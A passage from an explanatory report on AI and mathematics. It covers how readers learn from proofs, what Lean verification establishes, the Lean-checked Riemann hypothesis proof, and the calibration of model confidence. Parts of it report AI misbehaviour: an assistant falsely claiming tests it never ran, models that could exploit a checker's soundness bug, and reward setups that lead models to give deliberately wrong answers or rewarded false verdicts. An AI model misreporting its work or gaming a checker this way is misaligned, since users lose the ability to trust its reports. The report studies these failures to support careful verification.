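and $n(n+1)$ is always even, so each step up adds a multiple of 6. A user who believes the assistant has a correct theorem and a false idea of what induction can do, and may give up on it in the next problem too.

A false account of the assistant's work is worse when there is no proof yet. If an assistant says it has tested a conjecture on the first 10,000 cases and has not, the user may spend weeks trying to prove something false. An assistant may also adopt a lemma because the user suggested it, then write a mathematical justification that leaves this out, so the user thinks they have an independent second opinion. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) records a similar problem with checking, where the model gave a wrong formula with complete confidence and confidently confirmed it when asked to verify it.

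Users can guard against some of this by asking for a test's code and output instead of a summary, or for a full proof, which has to state its assumptions. The only way to check the model's account of a failed approach is to try that approach again. The model's longer reasoning is still worth reading where it is available. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that such text can be informative even if it is not completely faithful, and the gap between 87.5% and 28.6% supports this.

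### Whether explanations help readers

There is little controlled evidence on whether explanations written by models help people understand a proof or find its flaw. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to judge solutions to grade-school problems and locate any faulty step. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. Each student used only one of four formats, and a given solution had the same content in all four.

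| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| One step at a time, with coloured numbers | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Locating the faulty step is a better test, and students did clearly better at it with the graph than with plain text. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the percentages are more informative than the reported significance. They suggest that layout helps people find errors in simple calculations, but they cannot show whether the explanation itself helped, because every group had one.

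The best evidence on understanding comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues' study of 16 students. Each student studied some proofs with the interactive system and others as plain text with the chatbot, then answered questions from memory. A grader who did not know which tool students had used gave their answers an average of 2.59 out of 3 for proofs studied with the interactive system and 1.67 for those studied with the chatbot. The system made no difference to how well students reordered a proof's scrambled steps. Students tried 10.8 examples on average with the system, far more than the number of questions they asked the chatbot, so the benefit may have come largely from how quickly they could try things out. The proofs were short, students were tested immediately, and no group read the proofs without AI.

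Readers' opinions are an unreliable measure of how well a format explains a proof. Thirteen of the 16 students preferred the interactive system, but students also liked "e-proofs", an earlier computer format that highlighted and explained the logical links in a proof. Fuller and colleagues describe a 2010 test in which students who used e-proofs did no better than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and significantly worse than students who saw it in a lecture.

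Readers seem to learn more from a proof when they produce the explanations themselves. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, trained students to explain proofs to themselves as they read. The trained students scored about 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test, a large effect, and a 15-minute version used in a lecture had lasting benefits. An assistant could therefore ask the reader why $n(n+1)$ must be even before explaining it. Ready-made help may have the opposite effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on fraction problems later did worse without it and gave up more easily. However, the experiments tested help with solving problems rather than explanations of proofs.

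## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it leaves unexplained

When Lean accepts a proof, the reader learns that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. That statement may not mean what its author intended, and the check doesn't help anyone see why the statement is true.

### Four questions to ask of a Lean proof

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions on the Xena blog to answer before trusting a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote.

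A formal statement may not match the informal one it is meant to express. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version stated for all *natural* numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this version is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept the proof.

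A Lean expert can check a one-line statement in moments, but some statements depend on many definitions that Mathlib lacks. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of such definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

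Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

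To check that a proof compiles, someone has to run Lean on every file and confirm that it reports no errors. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales says took 11 days to generate and fills 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

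**Does the code prove the intended statement?** Code can compile and still prove something else, for example if it redefines a word in the statement, much as one AlphaEvolve program redefined "length". To guard against this, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and a tool called `comparator` checks that the proof ends in exactly that statement. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, so any others suggest that the author assumed something instead of proving it.

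A false proof could pass Lean's check by exploiting a fault in the kernel, the small program that does the checking. Buzzard notes that the kernel has had such a fault, known as a soundness bug. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find one and use it. The usual defence is to run the proof through other checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share the same fault. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists the small kernel and the option of independent checking among the system's main features.

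Lean's logic may also raise doubts, because it is based on type theory instead of the set theory most mathematicians learn. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that shows how to translate each into the other, given some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, mathematicians had to apply all four questions to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

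$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$. Euler found that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes alone, so the function carries information about how the primes are spread out. According to the hypothesis, apart from some well-understood exceptions, $\zeta(s)$ is zero only where the real part of $s$ is $1/2$.

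Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The code also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions.

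Andrew Sutherland at MIT compiled the code, then Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon, and within a day dozens of people had done the same. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities gave their official verdict in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expresses "full confidence" in the proof and answers Buzzard's questions one by one. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

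Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that also covered the generalised version. All five final theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

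The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case for Buzzard's first question because its statement is short and experts had vetted it before there was any proof. The classification of finite simple groups has received less scrutiny on this point, although its code also compiles.

By coincidence, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis on the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had already spent months studying the draft. Some eight hours after the first post, Vakil wrote in an update that readers using AI models had told him of problems in the proof. Months of expert reading had not settled whether this proof was correct, although a day of computing had been enough to settle that question for the unreadable one.

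### Making the proof readable

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. All three involved Alpöge, made heavy use of AI and had Lean proofs. The most digested result, which had a human-readable proof, shows that the Euler equations for a fluid without friction can break down in finite time. The next shows the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper was technically readable and its strategy clear, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only as Lean code. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

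Readers soon worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The simplest version concerns a weighted count of prime powers minus its expected size:

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)y.$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the constant $\gamma$ is about 0.577. Each relevant zero $\rho$ of the zeta function adds a term $-y^\rho/(\rho(\rho-1))$ to $G(y)$. As $y$ grows, this term swings between positive and negative, and its size grows like $y$ to the power of the real part of $\rho$. If every real part is $1/2$, the sum of these terms never exceeds about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ in size. A zero with a larger real part would eventually cause much bigger swings.

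The proof uses this in three steps:

1. It shows that sums like $G(y)$ stay below roughly $\sqrt{y}$, or more precisely below $y^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ for any small $\varepsilon$, throughout certain long ranges of $y$.
2. It shows that a zero with real part above $1/2$ would break this bound. An upper bound is enough because the swings go both ways.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs, $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. If none has a real part above $1/2$, none can have one below it either, so they all lie on the line.

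The hard part is the first step, which uses chains of about $\sqrt{y}$ *theta lifts* (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another) and deep results on the symmetries of number systems. The online guide also reports a Lean check of only the later steps, with the bound from step 1 as an explicit assumption.

Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini and dated 22 November, explains steps 2 and 3 in the style of classical number theory. It works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. For step 1, however, it reduces the bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. These hypotheses show how much of the argument still lacks a written explanation, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof needs no such assumptions.

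Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic then worked with Claude to shorten the Lean code, and released the result on 25 November. It still proves all five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Cutting a proof this much must remove a lot of needless detail, but the shortest version is not necessarily the clearest. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

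The newest written account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), appeared on 2 December and builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It shows briefly how the Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper bound on an average over certain primes, but it does not derive the arithmetic estimate that the bound needs, which is the hard part. Rubinstein also explains how such a bound leads to the hypothesis without proving the hard part.

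Mathematicians want an explanation. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by the mathematician Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published on 4 December. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive introduction for beginners that starts from a sum one could do by hand.

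It is hard to predict how long a full explanation will take. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Some AI proofs have taken less time to understand. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result, and human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis*.

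### When the statement leaves out a condition

For most theorems, no expert has vetted a formal statement in advance. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger that a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant *specification risk*, and leave the human to deal with it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success by having it choose 100 conjectures in geometry and try to settle them. Two of its answers were correct only because the question lacked a condition, which shows how such a mismatch can happen.

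One conjecture says that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions $f(x,y)$ can satisfy a particular equation. The equation requires a certain combination of the second derivatives of

$$w=(\det D^2f)^a$$

to be zero, where $D^2f$ is the table of second derivatives of $f$ and $a$ is a number outside a given range. The study's version did not exclude $a=0$. But anything positive to the power 0 is 1, so $w$ is constant, its derivatives are all zero, and the equation holds for every suitable $f$. The model offered $f=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+x^4$, which is not quadratic. This refutes the conjecture as written but says nothing about the case its authors cared about.

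The other conjecture concerned *varifolds*, generalised surfaces whose sheets carry weights. The original problem requires the weights to be whole numbers, but the study's version left this requirement out. The model built a counterexample from parallel planes with weights between 0 and 1. Lean accepted both answers, but Khaitan and colleagues counted them as failures.

The team also used *back-translation* to check its formal statements. One model translated the Lean statement back into literal mathematical English and was told to preserve any discrepancy rather than repair it. A second model checked the result against the source statement for missing conditions, changed conclusions and assumptions that nothing could satisfy. This check caught two real errors in an earlier draft. In one, the Lean statement omitted a change of scale, which would have made one of its assumptions impossible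 to satisfy and the theorem vacuous. In the other, the Lean version of the varifold result dropped the claim that the weights were not whole numbers.

Yet all thirteen Lean files passed the final check for faithfulness, including the two that answered flawed questions. Those two probably passed because their Lean code matched the questions as written, mistakes included. Back-translation only compares the formal statement with the written question, so someone who knows the original problem still has to read the question and check that it is what the mathematician meant.

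Khaitan and colleagues also report that several of the Lean theorems take standard geometric facts as assumptions, because Mathlib lacks some of the geometry that the conjectures need. Lean has proved that the conclusions follow if these facts hold. The usual list of axioms does not reveal the assumptions, because they are part of the theorems themselves. The team labelled each assumption and cited its source, so a reader can judge them without having to find them in the code.

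### When the paper and the Lean code give different proofs

Even a faithful formal statement does not guarantee that the written proof is right. On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that their arguments differ.

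They trace this to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system drafts Lean code from the written proof, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper, so the system can repair or replace a faulty step without anyone noticing. For example, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to formalise a wrong proof that

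$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The wrong proof factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x=0$, although $p(0)=1$. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have believed that the original proof was sound.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one mismatch concerns an operation $N^{-1}$, which undoes a particular kind of differentiation. The paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$ using the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the closest Lean result needs $m+5$:

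$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\quad\text{(paper)},\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}\quad\text{(Lean)}.$$

Both arguments split $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$ and add up their contributions. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like $1/|k|^3$. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that applies only if they shrink like $1/|k|^4$, which requires one more derivative. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so the paper's stronger bound looks right. But Lean hasn't checked it, so anyone who uses that bound elsewhere is relying on the paper alone.

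The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound on a pressure term depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean proof's bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, but they argue that it needs the same peer review as any other paper. One reply is that a Lean proof can establish a paper's theorem without following the paper's argument. OpenAI describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which is a weaker claim than saying the code checks them line by line. This reply answers the objection for the main theorem, but mathematicians also read papers for their methods and intermediate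 results.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still check a particular paper. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes, although confirming them by hand took much longer. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

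The Riemann proof avoided this mismatch at first because, as Torres points out, there was no written proof that could differ from the code. Each new written account makes a mismatch possible again. Lean has not checked Rubinstein's prose or Holtz's, so either could contain an undetected error even though the theorem is certain. The illustrated guide makes such errors easier to find by linking each step to the Lean code it describes, so readers can compare the two.

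## How sure a model says it is, and how often it is right

Before there is a proof for Lean to check, a mathematician has to decide which conjectures are worth a week's work and which of the model's lemmas to rely on. The model's stated confidence is often the only guide, and it is useful only if it is related to how often the model is right.

### A hundred conjectures the model expected to settle

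On 12 August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked for problems that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each problem a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99. By 1 September it had tried all 100, using web search, numerical computation and separate instances for research and review.

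Only 87 of the problems were fair tests. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including two that it had found while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement, and two lacked the conditions described in the previous section. The model settled 9 of the 87, or 10.3%. That is a lot of open problems for three weeks, but its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies that it would settle about 54.

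There are three standard ways to score such forecasts. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability on problem $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. The *Brier score* is the average squared error:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The model scored 0.351. Saying 0.5 for every problem would have scored 0.25, because the squared error is then 0.25 whatever happens, so the model's forecasts were worse than no information at all. Saying 9/87 every time would have scored

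$$\tfrac{9}{87}\left(1-\tfrac{9}{87}\right)\approx 0.093.$$

Nobody knew that success rate in advance, so 0.093 is a demanding target, but anyone could have matched the 0.25.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration more directly. It groups the forecasts into bands, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more problems:

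$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|.$$

Khaitan and colleagues used five bands.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
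| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column sums to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. The model was overconfident in every band, so this is also the difference between its average forecast and its success rate. Since no forecast could be below 0.5, a success rate of 10.3% guaranteed an ECE of at least 0.397. But the model had picked these problems because it predicted it would solve most of them, so the 0.5 minimum does not justify its overconfidence.

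AUROC, which came up earlier, looks only at the order of the forecasts. Here the 9 solved and 78 unsolved problems make 702 pairs to compare, with ties counting one half. The table is enough for a rough calculation. Each of the two solved problems in the lowest band ties with 40 unsolved ones and beats none, which is worth 20. The solved problem in the next band beats those 40 and ties with 18, which is worth 49. Continuing in this way gives

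$$\frac{2(20)+1(49)+3(65)+3(74.5)}{702}\approx 0.72.$$

The exact forecasts give 0.714.

Halving every forecast would change the Brier score and the ECE a great deal but leave the AUROC the same, because the AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the problems. An overconfident model can therefore still help someone choose problems. The model gave 17 problems a probability of 0.75 or more and solved 4 of them (23.5%). It solved only 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for 17 problems could expect about 1.8 solutions by picking at random, compared with 4 from the problems the model rated most likely. Taken literally, the model's probabilities implied at least 12 solutions among those 17.

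The forecasts were too high by 0.513 on average, and the square of that error makes up about three-quarters of the Brier score. Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.087, slightly better than forecasting the true success rate every time. Most of the error therefore came from uniform overconfidence, and the relative order of the forecasts added a little real information.

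Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. For example, it gave its highest forecast, 0.90, to a problem about minimal surfaces, but only reduced the problem to a family of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave 0.85 to another problem, which it reduced to finding the signs of two explicit quantities, but it got no further.

### How far to trust the ranking

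The evidence for overconfidence is strong. Even if we count all 100 problems and accept every answer, the model's success rate is 13% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.494.

The evidence that the model's ranking helps is much weaker, because it rests on nine successes that were not independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Eight of the successes were among the lesser-known conjectures. The model solved only one better-known conjecture, to which it had given the lowest forecast allowed.

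Khaitan and colleagues do not report how many attempts or how much computing each problem received, so effort may also have varied. If the model worked harder on problems it rated highly, the extra effort would explain part of its success on them, and the ranking would look better than it was. Without those figures, the comparison of 4 in 17 with 5 in 70 also does not show that following the ranking saves computing time. The study covers only one model and one field, and it has no forecasts below 0.5, where a model might be better or worse at telling hard problems from hopeless ones.

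### Why a model that rarely succeeds can look well calibrated

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence in written proofs on a larger scale, using 398 theorems from papers at two theoretical computer science conferences. Each model received a theorem with its definitions and had access to the earlier literature, but not to the source paper's proof. It wrote a proof in prose and stated its confidence. Three instances of GPT-5.5 then judged the proof, which counted as a success if at least two passed it. One of the study's authors read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct.

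Yang and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each band, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. They ran each model at two or three effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, so the table gives ranges.

| Model | Calibration error | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.7–2.5% | 1.8–2.3% |
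| GPT-5.5 | 17.3–19.1% | 10.1–10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3–11.7% | 12.1–18.1% |

The model that failed most often was the best calibrated by this measure. A model that proved 8 of the 398 theorems and gave 2% confidence every time would have almost no calibration error, because its stated confidence would match its success rate. Its Brier score would be 0.02, which is excellent. But its confidence would not help a reader tell which 8 proofs were correct, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Yang and colleagues warn that Opus 4.8's low errors may have arisen this way, but they did not report AUROC, which would have shown whether this happened.

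The same thing can happen to a model that usually succeeds. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), one version of a 30-billion-parameter model answered about 83% of a set of mathematics problems correctly. It had an ECE of 0.023, among the best in the comparison, but an AUROC of 0.508. Finlay and colleagues conclude that it gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. Calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

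Comparing models with similar success rates is fairer. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had 10.8% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 19.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had 12.1% accepted and an error of 11.7%. This suggests that the newer model is better calibrated, although its error varies between effort settings with no clear pattern.

GPT-5.6 Sol's errors here are also far smaller than the 51 points in the conjecture study. The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. The theorems in TCSAlgBench all had known proofs, and the models could give any confidence from 0 to 1. They also gave it while writing a proof, when they already had an argument to assess, whereas the model in the conjecture study forecast its success before it began.

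Neither study gives confidence results for GPT-6 Astra or later models, but overconfidence has been common in earlier ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models released since late 2024 on tasks that included filling in missing steps in chains of equations. Many were so overconfident on this task that a simple rule such as "accept anything above 90%" would have been unreliable.

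### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. The model produces the figure as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer. Damani and colleagues compared such stated figures with signals taken from inside a model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which they had trained on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

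| Source of the confidence figure | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Average probability the model gave to the pieces of its answer | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The probability the model gave to the text of its answer was hardly more informative than its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while it is still reasoning. By the time it writes the answer out, it gives the next symbols a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

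A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes an answer. Researchers choose the weights using answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can pick up information that the model's words leave out. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward for giving one verdict, without checking whether it was correct. The model learned to give that verdict even when it was false, but a probe fitted before the training could still read the true answer. Probes need access to the model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. The separate classifier did best, but it is a second large model that someone has to train and run alongside the first.

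Users can measure agreement among samples without such access. A user can ask a model for the same integral twenty times and, if fourteen attempts give the same value, take 70% as a rough confidence in that value. Each attempt takes more computation, and if the model consistently makes the same mistake, this method will give high confidence to a wrong answer. Proofs are harder to compare than integrals because two correct proofs may have little in common, and proofs that reach the same conclusion may both be wrong.

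Repeated sampling also offers a check on stated confidence. If a problem has only one right answer, the confidence a model attaches to its different answers should not add up to more than 100%. A model that answers 12 with 80% confidence and then 15 with 70% must be overconfident about at least one answer. Damani and colleagues found totals above 100% on unfamiliar kinds of question, even in models they had trained to be calibrated.

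It also matters when the model states its confidence. Before it starts work, it can only estimate how often it would solve a problem like this one. Afterwards, it can judge the answer it has reached. Finlay and colleagues asked for both figures, training the first to match the share of several attempts that succeeded and the second to match whether this attempt did. A drop from the first to the second would be a sign to the user that the work had gone badly. On questions outside mathematics, the confidence of the smaller of their two models rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but too small for a user to rely on in any single case.

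### A reward for honest numbers

Damani and colleagues added a term to the right-or-wrong reward that gives a model a reason to state its confidence accurately. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

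$$p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)-(1-p)q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Once the model has chosen its answer, $p^2$ is fixed, and the other term is smallest when $q=p$. The best report is therefore the true probability, which scores $p^2$ on average. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% scores 0.49 on average, while reporting 100% scores 0.40. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

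If we drop the first of the two terms and reward only calibration, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of 0 when $p=0$, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and its accuracy on mathematics fell to almost zero. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

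They also tried keeping the first term and doubling the penalty. The best expected reward is then

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On hard problems, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence pays better than an honest attempt. On one collection of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty did no visible harm. On a harder collection, the model's accuracy on the easiest third of problems fell from 53% to zero. Under Damani and colleagues' original reward it was 51%.

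Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their reward on 15,000 mathematics problems. Its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.47. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 72.9% respectively. Users can also ask a question several times and weight each answer by its stated confidence, which gave better results than a plain majority vote.

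Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty improves its calibration much less than training does. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, prompting reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward from 0.37 to 0.34, while training with the new reward reduced it to 0.03.

The two-figure method of Finlay and colleagues uses the same kind of penalty and did better still on mathematics with numerical answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.092 and 0.75 under Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with right-or-wrong training. These results slightly overstate the method's performance, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

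### A reward for "I don't know"

Sometimes a user would rather have no answer than an unreliable one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where the developer picks $t$ between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues trace this rule to Kalai and colleagues, whose complaint about tests that reward guessing appeared earlier. The expected reward for answering is

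$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so the model should answer only if it is more than $t$ sure of being right. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. Some developers give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer without thinking of these rewards as setting a threshold, but *TIAR* (2026) points out that they set it at one half. Others give 1, $t$ and 0 respectively, which is the same rule as the one above after rescaling.

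The two rewards are closely related. Someone who says "70% sure" is in effect willing to answer at any threshold below 0.7 and at none above it. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the threshold rule over all values of $t$ produces safe rewards for stated confidence. If we give each threshold the weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer stated with confidence $q$ earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

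and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2.$$

These are exactly the payments in Damani and colleagues' rule.

Abstention is hard to train in practice. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on grade-school problems with a very small model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that success rate, answering and abstaining have the same average reward when $t$ is about 0.70. Every training run ended with the model answering more than 20% of problems as long as answering had the higher average reward, and 20% or fewer once the average reward for abstaining was sufficiently higher. This may be too much abstention, because a model with an average success rate of 70% can still solve many problems almost every time, and it should keep answering those.

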